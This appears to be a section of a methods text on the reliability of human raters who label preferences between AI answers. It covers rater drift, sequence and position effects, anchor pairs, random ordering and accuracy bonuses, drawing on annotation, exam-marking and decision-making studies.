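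| Form of drift | In exam marks | In preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lower average | Mostly cancels, but more pairs marked "neither valid" |
| Centrality | Marks cluster in the middle | More "slightly better", fewer "much better" |
| Falling accuracy | Marks follow quality less closely | More labels that change when a pair is repeated |
| Changing weights | Some kinds of script gain or lose marks | More wins for longer, warmer or more cautious answers |

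Becoming stricter about one kind of fault can change which of two answers a rater prefers. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) compared two reviewers who scored recordings of an AI job interviewer. One was stricter than the other by 1.40 standard deviations on the AI's response delays but by only 0.13 on conversation structure. A preference rater who became stricter only about factual errors would increasingly reject whichever answer had more of them.

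### Falling agreement in a Setswana labelling project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracked three raters for about ten weeks. All three were students of African languages and native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language. They labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They were paid hourly and, after a short training round, worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets.

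Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. This version of kappa treats all labels as equally likely by chance, so with five labels, 0.92 corresponds to raw agreement of about 94% and 0.60 to about 68%. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which conventionally counts as "excellent" but does not show the decline.

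Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgement was negative. Where a rater drew the line between the two could easily change.

The raters also gave the same label in longer runs. Average run length rose from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but a change in the mix of labels could produce the same rise. If tweets arrive in random order, a careful rater's average run length is:

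average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.62 identical labels. A batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets would give 1.85 even if the rater were careful.

Faster labeling doesn't seem to have caused the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still stable. Raters also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because raters may have spent extra time on hard tweets, which could hide some harm from haste.

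Agreement varied most with the time between the first and last rater's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. They recommend that all raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

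However, the time gap grew as the batches and the semester progressed. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh with the end of the semester. Tweets with long gaps were therefore mostly from later batches, labelled when students had other work to do. The published breakdown pools all the batches, so it can't separate these explanations.

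The three raters may have conferred on the tweets they labeled within a minute of each other, where agreement was 0.98. At 10 to 20 seconds per tweet, people who label the same tweet within a minute are only a few tweets apart. This happened 901 times, so they probably worked through long stretches of the list together, perhaps in the same room. The paper describes them as working independently, and the software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. Conferring would also explain why agreement fell to 0.80 as soon as the gap exceeded a minute and was no lower for gaps of several hours. If the high agreement came from similar energy levels, it should have fallen more gradually.

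Having all three raters label a tweet within 48 hours might also raise agreement without improving the labels. If their standards drift in the same direction, they will agree more when they label a tweet on the same day than weeks apart, but their standards will have drifted just as far.

### Stable workers on Mechanical Turk

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found much less change. They analysed three projects on Mechanical Turk that lasted three to nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. These are the results for workers who completed at least 100 tasks:

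| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An individual's accuracy moved by only about three percentage points on average, up or down. Workers who checked answers also got about 25% faster.

Accuracy here meant agreement with a majority of other workers, so it could miss drift that all the workers shared. But when new workers checked a sample of 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdict matched the original 99.3% of the time. Shared drift therefore seems unlikely, at least in judgments about simple facts in images.

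Workers did save effort where nobody was checking. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in their image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. A few workers ended up writing phrases that would fit almost any image. Preference raters might do the same when they write reasons for their choices.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers only do enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a standard of either 96% or 70% correct on gold questions, and showed only some of them their current score. Accuracy averaged 93% to 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference, so the risk of rejection didn't change how carefully people worked. But it did affect who stayed, because 200 of the 267 workers who had the 96% standard and could see their scores stopped after falling below it.

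### Why the two studies differ

The amount of work can't explain why the students' agreement fell while the Mechanical Turk workers stayed accurate. At 10 to 20 seconds a tweet, each student spent 10 to 20 hours labelling, whereas the median image describer in Hata and colleagues' analysis worked for about 23 hours.

Pay is not an obvious explanation either. The students earned an hourly wage, which gave them no reason to rush, while the stable workers earned a fixed sum per task, intended to equal about $6 an hour. However, those workers had 2.5 hours for tasks that took about four minutes, so the study provides little evidence about piece rates combined with tight time limits.

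Selection probably matters more. The Mechanical Turk workers needed a 95% approval rating to start and could leave whenever they got bored or their work was rejected, so the table leaves out anyone who got worse and quit before the hundredth task. The three students, by contrast, had to finish a fixed set of tweets, even when they had tests and deadlines.

The tasks also differ in that judging whether a tweet is negative or neutral depends partly on the worker's standards, unlike judging whether a zebra in a photograph has stripes. Other studies that repeat items after a delay fit this explanation. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decisions over 99% of the time when the same wording came up weeks or months later. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether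 certain phrasings in research papers were annoying, which is a matter of taste. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label only 61 times and the other 67 times.

A rater can be consistent on one part of a task but not on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments' functions differently.

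Preference work combines features of both main studies. Vendors test raters and drop the weakest, which should help keep standards stable, but raters often have to decide how much detail or caution is too much. They may therefore stay consistent for longer in spotting obvious errors than in judging length and tone.

### Evidence from exam marking

Individual exam markers change how they mark over the years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency in one year were a poor guide to the next.

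Changes in a rater's standards can still have only a small effect on final marks. In research summarised in Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company did the research itself and scores exams, so it has an interest in the result.

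These findings are compatible if changes in different directions cancel out. The same cancellation would help preference labels unless most raters drifted the same way.

Expertise may also help raters stay consistent. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several undergraduates marked the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.82 for the instructor and somewhere between 0.46 and 0.68 for the least consistent undergraduate.

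### Why preference campaigns hide drift

Zhang and Esposito show how a change of raters can hide a change in the system they are rating. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI interviewer. The raw scores stayed flat, but a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the AI interviewer had improved by about 0.1 standard deviations a month.

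The adjustment was possible because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. But if both had become stricter at the same rate, the scores would have looked exactly as if the agent had got worse, because comparing raters with each other shows only how they differ, not how their standards have changed together.

During a preference campaign, the developer may replace the models that write the answers at the same time as the guidelines change and the vendor hires new raters. If raters choose the longer answer more often in the fourth month than in the first, any of these changes could be the reason, as could a drift in the raters' own standards. Falling agreement is just as hard to interpret, because newer models may produce pairs of answers that are closer in quality.

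Outside researchers have even less data on these changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually leave out workload and breaks. Without identities, nobody can tell whether a rater's standards changed or a different rater took over.

Showing items in random order partly protects comparisons from changes in a rater's standards. In the study of annoying phrasings, one rater labeled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day. Because the items were in random order, the change affected all groups of papers alike. A developer could similarly spread each model's answers across the whole labeling campaign, unless the model didn't exist when the campaign began.

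### Repeating a fixed set of pairs

The most direct way to detect drift is to show raters the same pairs again. Unlike gold questions, these anchor pairs don't need a known right answer, because the company only compares new labels with old ones. Exam boards call a similar procedure trend scoring. In Donoghue, McClellan and Hess's *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, markers of a later exam rescore papers from an earlier one.

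Suppose a company finds that its raters choose the longer answer more often than they did three months ago. The guidelines have not changed. The company assigns current pairs to raters at random and has its original raters label the anchor pairs again.

| Share of labels favouring the longer answer | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, current pairs | 55% | 65% |
| Original raters, current pairs | 55% | 62% |
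| Original raters, anchor pairs | 55% | 59% |

The raters and pairs in the last row are the same in both months, so the four-point rise is drift. If drift affects current pairs by the same amount, the newer answers account for another three points and the new raters for the remaining three. If the guidelines change, the company can measure the effect of the revision separately by repeating the anchor pairs just before and after it.

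Many labels will change even without drift. Suppose 20 raters each repeat 50 anchor pairs and change 30% of their labels, close to the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Without drift, about 150 of the 1,000 labels would switch to the longer answer and 150 would switch away from it. With a four-percentage-point drift toward longer answers, the counts would be about 170 and 130. If the labels are independent, chance alone produces a gap of more than 34 only about 5% of the time, so the company would probably notice this gap of 40. With the same drift, a single rater would switch to the longer answer about eight or nine times and away from it six or seven times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

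Choosing the anchor pairs at random, without looking at their labels, prevents the selection method from creating false signs of drift. If the company instead picks 100 pairs on which raters first chose the longer answer, about 30 labels will switch to the shorter one even if nobody has drifted. Exam researchers face a similar problem. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, describes how researchers often select papers by their original score, for example by taking an equal number from each score category. Donoghue and colleagues warn that common analyses of rescored papers assume the wrong sampling model.

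To keep raters from relying on memory, the company can swap the two answers' positions and use a different part of the anchor set each month. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* swapped the positions when it repeated pairs after a long delay.

### What recalibration has achieved

Recalibration usually means having raters label some reference items, compare their labels with agreed ones and discuss the differences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for preference data. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend relabelling a small fixed set before each batch, but didn't try this in their project. There seems to be no published trial of recalibration with preference raters.

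In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) gave team leaders feedback on how severe their exam essay markers were, and the leaders passed it on. Over five marking periods, the markers drifted towards the average severity. Feedback may have caused this, but markers who work together might converge without it, and convergence doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

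Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Twenty-five people identified persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues, attended a calibration session, labelled about 175 more dialogues over two weeks, and then relabelled the first 30. Agreement between them barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.319 to 0.327. The calibration session was limited to general questions and deliberately avoided working through examples, so a session built around specific disagreements might have improved agreement more.

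Participants kept only 65% of their original technique labels, but Markiewicz and colleagues think much of the change was learning. People replaced vague labels with more specific ones, and a language model given 30 examples from the final round identified techniques slightly better than one given examples from the first (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). However, the test labels were also made after the calibration session, so the final-round examples may have matched them better because both followed the same clarifications.

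If drift is partly learning, training raters to reproduce their first labels would undo some of the improvement. A company should have experts review the anchor pairs that many raters now label differently, without telling the experts which label is newer. If the experts prefer the newer labels, the company should update its reference labels instead of retraining its raters.

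## How one item affects the judgement of the next

A rater who has just read a terrible answer may rate the next one higher by comparison, or may keep looking for faults and rate it lower. In both cases, the new label depends partly on the previous item. This is called a sequence effect, and unlike rater drift, it can change direction from one item to the next.

### Four kinds of carry-over

Assimilation, also called anchoring, pulls a judgement towards the previous one, for example when the rater starts from the last score and adjusts it too little. Contrast pushes a judgement away from the previous one, as when an average answer looks poor after an excellent one. A rater influenced by the gambler's fallacy expects labels to alternate, so after choosing the left-hand answer three times, they start to feel that the right-hand one is due. In key repetition, the rater presses the same key as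 last time without reading.

A simple regression can detect all of these:

present score = baseline + a × quality + b × previous score

Let b be the change in an answer's score for each one-point increase in the previous score. If only the answer's quality affects its score, b is zero. Suppose an answer would get a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 if the previous score was also a 4. If b is 0.1, the answer gets 4.3 after a 7 and 3.7 after a 1. This shift towards the previous score is called assimilation. If b is −0.1, the answer gets 3.7 after a 7 and 4.3 after a 1. This shift away from the previous score is called contrast.

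The sign of b narrows the explanation to two effects, so a researcher needs other clues to choose between them.

| Effect | Sign of b | Other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Positive | Quality still matters, so a is well above zero |
| Repetition of the same key | Positive, close to 1 | Quality hardly matters, so a is close to zero |
| Contrast | Negative | Depends on how good the previous item was |
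| Gambler's fallacy | Negative | Depends on the previous label, and grows after a run of the same label |

A pooled regression can also miss opposite effects in different raters. If a tenth of raters always repeat the same key (b = 1) and the rest tend to alternate (b = −0.1), the average is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the data would appear to contain no sequence effect.

### Crowdsourced labels

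In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) ran regressions of this kind on existing datasets, using expert labels or an average of many workers' scores as the measure of quality. In one task, which resembles preference labelling, workers read about two events and chose which had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the logistic coefficient on the previous label was −0.567, which means the odds of giving a label were multiplied by about 0.57 if the worker had just given the same one. For example, if a worker had a 50% chance of giving a label after the opposite one, the chance of giving it after the same one would be 36%.

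Among all workers on that task, the coefficient was +0.198 and not statistically significant. (It is described as negative in the paper's text but is positive in the results table.) Mathur and colleagues suggest that some workers gave every item the same label, which would hide the alternation in other workers' labels.

Translation scores, by contrast, tended to move toward the previous score. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each of 100 translations captured the meaning of a reference text. For good workers, b was 0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the present score by 0.03 standard deviations. For workers whose scores failed the quality checks, b was 0.192. Among good workers, b fell with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last.

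The small effect of 0.03 may be an underestimate. Everyone who rated a batch saw the translations in the same order, and the researchers used the workers' average score as the measure of quality. That average already included any carry-over the workers shared, so the regression could not detect it. In a comparison that didn't adjust for quality, translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Part of that gap could be due to chance in the order of the translations, but more workers would not have removed it.

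Mathur and colleagues found that one headline had no significant effect on the rating of the next when workers rated headlines for individual emotions such as anger and fear. They suggest this may be because workers gave six other ratings between one anger rating and the next, though the dataset was also small. If the gap did reduce the effect, the written reasons that many preference projects require may also reduce it somewhat, because they too separate one judgement from the next.

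### A poor start and a long batch

Search relevance judgements show contrast over a longer run of documents. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had 82 people judge documents on unfamiliar topics. For about the first 40% of the documents, some participants saw mostly good ones and others saw mostly poor ones. Everyone then judged a mixed set. People who had started with poor documents tended to give higher scores to later ones, which suggests that they were applying a lower standard. Scholer and colleagues recommend showing assessors documents of varied relevance early.

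The experiment used a more extreme opening than random order is likely to produce. If half of all documents are poor, the chance that the first 20 are all poor is about one in a million. But a preference project could easily create such a run by sending out answers from one weak model in a batch, or by sorting prompts by subject.

*Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* also reports that people's labels depend on the quality of the last document they judged for the same query.

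An item's position in the batch can affect its label even if the item just before it has no effect. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people, each of whom judged 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language.

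The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom, but their data can't separate these from contrast or assimilation, because all 15 people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. The evidence for any effect is also weaker than the reported significance suggests. With 3,000 tweets in batches of 50, each position contained only 60 different tweets, yet the reported standard errors are about as small as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, even though each tweet had about 15 labels. If milder tweets happened to fall late in several batches, the decline would look much the same.

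### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied 150,357 decisions by US asylum judges, about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires, and decisions by the Indian loan officers from the pay experiment described earlier. In all three groups, people were less likely to say yes if they had just said yes.

The share of decisions that this changes is:

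share changed = 2 × drop after a yes × share of yes decisions × share of no decisions

If yes and no are equally common and people are 10 percentage points less likely to say yes after a yes than after a no, they say yes 45% of the time after a yes and 55% after a no. Each figure is five points from 50%, so carry-over changes 5% of decisions. The middle three shares in the table below come from Chen and colleagues, and the first and last come from the formula.

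| Decisions | Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all cases | 0.5 points | 0.2% |
| Asylum judges without extreme grant rates, similar cases on the same day | 3.3 points | 1.6% |
| Loan officers, pay for every approval | 8 points | 2.6% |
| Loan officers with moderate approval rates, same pay | 23 points | 9% |
| Umpires, called strikes | 0.9 points | 0.4% |

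The umpire figures are the most convincing evidence of mistakes, because cameras recorded where each pitch went. The asylum data can't show which decisions were wrong, but courts assigned cases to judges at random and judges generally heard them in order of arrival, so strong and weak cases are unlikely to have alternated.

The effect was stronger after two identical decisions in a row. After granting asylum twice in a row, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant it again than after two refusals. This fits the gambler's fallacy, although contrast with the last two cases could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation because, once they accounted for the previous asylum or loan decision, measures of how strong the previous case was did not help predict the next decision. They concede that they may have measured strength too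 poorly to rule out contrast.

In a 2014 draft of the paper, Chen and colleagues use a model to explain which decisions are most at risk. A person who believes in the gambler's fallacy acts as if cases were drawn from a small urn without replacement. Suppose a rater thinks of the next six comparisons as an urn with three wins for the left-hand answer and three for the right. After one left-hand win, two of the remaining five are left-hand wins, so the rater begins the next comparison believing that the left-hand answer has a 40% chance of winning.

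Reading the answers can override this belief. If the evidence favours the left by nine to one, the odds that the left is better are 0.4 / 0.6 × 9, or six to one, and the rater still picks the left. If the evidence favours the left by only 1.2 to one, the odds are 0.8 to one, and the rater wrongly picks the right. Umpires behaved much as the model predicts, with a bias ten to fifteen times larger on pitches near the edge of the strike zone than on obvious ones.

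A short timer could strengthen the gambler's fallacy in preference labels, because a hurried rater gathers less evidence to correct the expectation that the next item will differ from the last. Loan officers who spent longer on a file showed a weaker effect, but they chose how long to spend, so the effect may have been weaker only because they were more careful people.

When officers' pay depended on whether the loan performed, the drop of 8 percentage points shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the drop shrank from 23 points to about 5. Because pay was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that it caused the change.

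It is less clear that the pay reduced a belief in alternation. Some officers who were paid for every approval may have scattered rejections among their approvals to feel or appear conscientious, which would also produce alternation. The experimenters told the officers that nobody would see the order of their decisions, but preference raters have no such assurance. A rater who is guessing may alternate on purpose, because a long run of the same label looks careless in the logs.

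These effects will probably differ in size when people rate AI answers. A rater may spend ten minutes on a pair and write a reason before seeing the next, while an umpire may see the next pitch within a minute. The effect of one decision on the next was stronger between consecutive pitches, and between asylum cases on the same day. But asylum hearings typically last several hours, so long tasks don't guarantee protection from the effect.

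### How far pairwise comparison helps

Comparing two answers side by side removes one kind of contrast effect. A superb answer in the previous pair may make the rater stricter, but the strictness applies equally to both answers in the next pair, so it doesn't affect which one the rater chooses. A rater's general severity cancels out for the same reason.

Contrast can still affect how strongly the rater prefers one answer. After a pair in which one answer was dangerous nonsense, a moderate gap may look small, and the rater may choose "slightly better" instead of "much better". Some projects, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, also ask raters to score each answer alone before comparing them, which requires the rating scale that comparison was meant to avoid. A mediocre answer scored just after an excellent one may get too low a score, and the rater may then rank it too low as well. In a set of nine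 answers, that answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs.

When raters compare pairs, they can also favor an answer because it comes first or second, which can't happen with single items. A rater in a hurry might read the first answer, find it good enough and only glance at the second. Or the rater might find three mistakes in the first answer, run out of time and choose the second without noticing its mistakes. It's hard to predict which habit would be more common.

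A position preference is easy to add to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B + position bonus)))

The bonus is positive when A comes first and negative, by the same amount, when A comes second. With a bonus of 0.4, two equally good answers split 60–40 in favour of whichever comes first. If A is better by one point, raters would choose it 73.1% of the time without the bonus, but the bonus raises this to 80.2% when A comes first and lowers it to 64.6% when A comes second. These two rates average 72.4%, so randomising the order removes nearly all the bias from the average. If a company always put its newest model's answers first, that model would keep the full advantage.

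A position preference can be detected from the labels alone, without experts or gold questions. If software assigns positions at random, the first answer should win about half the time, so a 55% win rate over thousands of pairs shows a bias. The same test doesn't work for a length preference, because longer answers may be better.

### Earlier turns and suggested labels

In a long conversation, a rater may compare two answers at every turn. A rater who preferred the left-hand model at the first turn may expect it to win again, or may judge its later answers more leniently. A better model should win repeatedly even if raters are unbiased, so a positive regression coefficient on the previous choice does not prove bias. To test for carry-over, a company could have fresh raters read the conversation and judge only the second turn. Shuffling the sides at each turn would stop raters from following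 a model by its position, although they might still recognise its style.

Labelling software can also cause anchoring. If it displays an automatic score or an AI model's suggested choice, a rater may start from that and adjust too little. Every rater sees the same suggestion for the same pair, so they would err in the same direction.

The suggestions may themselves be affected by earlier items. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tested AI models as judges of search relevance and found that their standards, like people's, could shift depending on the documents that came earlier in a batch. A company can reduce the risk by asking for the rater's own choice before showing the suggestion. It can measure any remaining influence by withholding the suggestion from a random half of the raters.

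### What random order repairs

Many crowdsourcing projects shuffle the items once and then give every rater the same shuffled list. This prevents deliberate patterns, but every rater still sees each item after the same predecessor. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A in 52% of cases, and A is on the left. In the previous pair, the left answer was obviously better, so nearly everyone has just chosen left. If choosing left lowers the chance of choosing left again by ten percentage points compared with choosing right, A's share falls by about five points, to 47%. With enough raters, a majority vote would then almost always pick the wrong answer.

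If each rater gets a separate random order, about half will have just chosen left and half right, and A's share returns to 52%. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate random orders for the same reason. The sequence effect still influences each rater, but the errors it causes are now random across raters, like those from carelessness, so collecting more labels cancels them out.

Showing each rater the items in a different order may reduce agreement between raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, each in a different random order. One rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they tended to score the next one as less subjective than they otherwise might have. The paper suggests that such differences in context may explain part of the disagreement between raters. With a shared order, the raters might have agreed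 more while making the same mistakes. A small fall in kappa after a company switches to separate orders therefore does not necessarily mean that label quality has fallen.

Random order doesn't make any single label more accurate, which matters when a project collects only one label per pair. The reward model can still average over many similar pairs, but an error analysis that examines individual labels would be less reliable. Random order also can't remove the effect of an anchor displayed with the item or a preference for the first answer, so the company has to shuffle answer positions separately. It can't be applied to the turns of a conversation, which have to stay in sequence.

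Companies should also avoid making each batch perfectly balanced. In the loan experiment, most sessions of six loans contained four good ones. In those sessions, the chance that the next loan was good fell from 67% to 60% after one good loan, so expecting a change was partly correct. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by adjusting for the true quality of each loan. If preference raters learned that the better answer was on the left in exactly five of every ten gold questions, they could use the count to guess the last few. Software should choose the side for each pair independently, even though this sometimes produces long runs.

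### Correcting for order statistically

A developer can also estimate the sequence effect and remove it while training the reward model. The difference in scores gets two extra terms:

score of A − score of B + p × position + c × previous choice

Position is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. Previous choice is +1 if the rater's last choice was on the side where A now appears, and −1 if it was on the other side. Training estimates p and c along with the scores. The developer leaves both terms out when the reward model scores new answers. If the effect fades with practice, as it did for translations, c can take a different value for the first few items in a session.

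Differences between raters can distort the estimated carry-over from one choice to the next. Suppose half the raters choose the left answer 60% of the time, the other half choose it 40% of the time, and no rater's last choice influences the next. Someone who has just chosen left is more likely to belong to the first group, so the chance of choosing left is 52% after a left choice and 48% after a right choice. A regression that ignores differences between raters would estimate a positive carry-over of four percentage points.

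The usual remedy, a separate baseline for each rater, creates the opposite error when each rater contributes only a few labels. The baseline is the average of the rater's own choices, so if one choice is left, the others must lean further right than that average. With six labels per rater, this alone would produce a coefficient of about −0.2. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting for each person's average in their other decisions.

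The regression needs a measure of quality too. Close pairs have no answer key, but a developer can use the choices of other raters who saw the same pair in a different order. If they all saw it in the same order, their average would contain the bias the developer is trying to remove.

A developer would need about 7,000 labels, with the two sides equally common, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop as modest as 3.3 percentage points, the size found among asylum judges in similar cases. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons is large enough if the developer has recorded who made the labels, in what order, and which answer appeared first in each comparison.

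## Bonuses tied to checked answers and repeated questions

A company can't see how carefully a rater reads, but it can pay for correct answers to gold questions, which careful reading makes more likely. Suppose it hides 20 gold questions in a batch of 200 comparisons and pays a $10 bonus to anyone who gets at least 17 of them right. A careful rater who answers 90% of gold questions correctly passes about 87% of the time. A rater who guesses on 40% of items and reads the rest carefully is right 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) and passes about 20% of the time. On average, the careful rater earns about $6.70 more in bonus pay per batch.

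The rater has to weigh that $6.70 against the extra work. Since the gold questions are hidden, the rater has to read all 200 comparisons properly, including the 80 that a careless rater would have guessed. If proper reading takes five minutes longer per comparison than guessing, those 80 add 400 minutes. A piece-rate rater who could otherwise earn $20 an hour gives up about $133, so the bonus would have to be about $200 to make careful reading worthwhile. An hourly rater is paid for those 400 minutes anyway, so the bonus only has to make up for the tedium. A small accuracy bonus is therefore much more likely to work with hourly pay than with a piece rate.

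### Proofreading for a bonus

Ho and colleagues tested accuracy bonuses on Mechanical Turk. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers planted 20 spelling mistakes. The base payment was 50 cents. Some workers were offered no bonus, some received an extra $1 whatever they found, and some earned the $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. The researchers also told half the workers that they would get the base payment if they found just one mistake, which made six treatments in all.

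This table shows the average number of mistakes found, compared with workers who had no bonus and no guarantee. The zero follows from the differences the paper reports.

| | No bonus | $1 for everyone | $1 for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | – | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Base payment guaranteed | −1.5 | about 0 | no significant change from the row above |

The unconditional dollar worked as well as the accuracy bonus but cost more. Without the guarantee, workers offered the accuracy bonus received $0.97 on average, compared with $1.50 for those given the unconditional dollar. Each additional mistake found cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional dollar.

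Ho and colleagues think unconditional pay helped because workers always suspect that a requester will reject poor work, and higher pay gives them more to lose. The guarantee should remove that fear, and workers who had the guarantee did find fewer mistakes. But fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation, because among workers with the guarantee, those who received the unconditional dollar still found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who received no bonus. Some may have wanted to do a better job for a more generous employer.

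A second experiment gives clearer support for tying the bonus to accuracy. Workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including workers who received the same dollar unconditionally. It made no significant difference whether the unconditional dollar was part of the advertised pay or came as a surprise, so surprise doesn't explain the benefit of higher pay.

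The size of the bonus also mattered in further proofreading tests. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. An earlier study may have found almost no benefit because its bonus was only three cents, on top of a 30-cent base.

The exact pass mark mattered less. Workers who had to match 75% of what others found spotted about 1.2 more mistakes than the control group. Those who had to match 25% spotted about 1.1 more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. A 100% target produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was unreachable and gave up.

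The wording of the target also had a surprisingly large effect. Workers told to find at least 25% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers told to find at least five. The article contained 20 mistakes, so 25% was at most five, but the workers didn't know that. Not knowing how many were enough may have kept them looking. A company could copy this by not revealing how many gold questions a batch contains, although the uncertainty might just be stressful in a job that lasts months rather than ten minutes.

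### When trying harder doesn't help

Bonuses made little difference in two other tasks. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text. They got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, so there was little room to improve. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but none of three bonus schemes raised it, probably because the workers couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

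Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In the proofreading and picture tasks, workers who spent more time did better work, while in the two transcription tasks time and quality were not significantly related. They suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether time and quality are related before offering a bonus. In preference work, everyone in the pilot would have to judge the same pairs, since harder pairs also take longer.

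Comparing AI answers can resemble any of these tasks. Finding a false date in a long answer is much like proofreading, so a bonus might well help. A rater with no medical training who compares two answers about drug interactions is more like the worker listening to an unfamiliar accent. In that case, an accuracy bonus would mostly reward people who already knew the answer, though it could still be useful if it attracted more of them.

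Better instructions may also be a cheaper way to raise accuracy than bonuses, which can't do much for raters who don't know what the company wants. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly gave 307 people different instructions for labelling images and offered some of them a £3 accuracy bonus on top of a £4.50 base. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with vague standards, while the bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. The group with both clear rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also took the longest. The gain from clearer rules might be smaller for preference labels, because each image took only a few seconds to label and rules for preferences are harder to write.

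### Double or nothing

An accuracy bonus usually gives raters a reason to guess when they don't know the answer, because a guess might be right. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a scheme that pays workers to skip those questions instead. The employer first chooses a confidence threshold, such as 75%. The bonus starts small. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1 / threshold, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. The payment works out as:

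payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × threshold^(number skipped), if no answer is wrong

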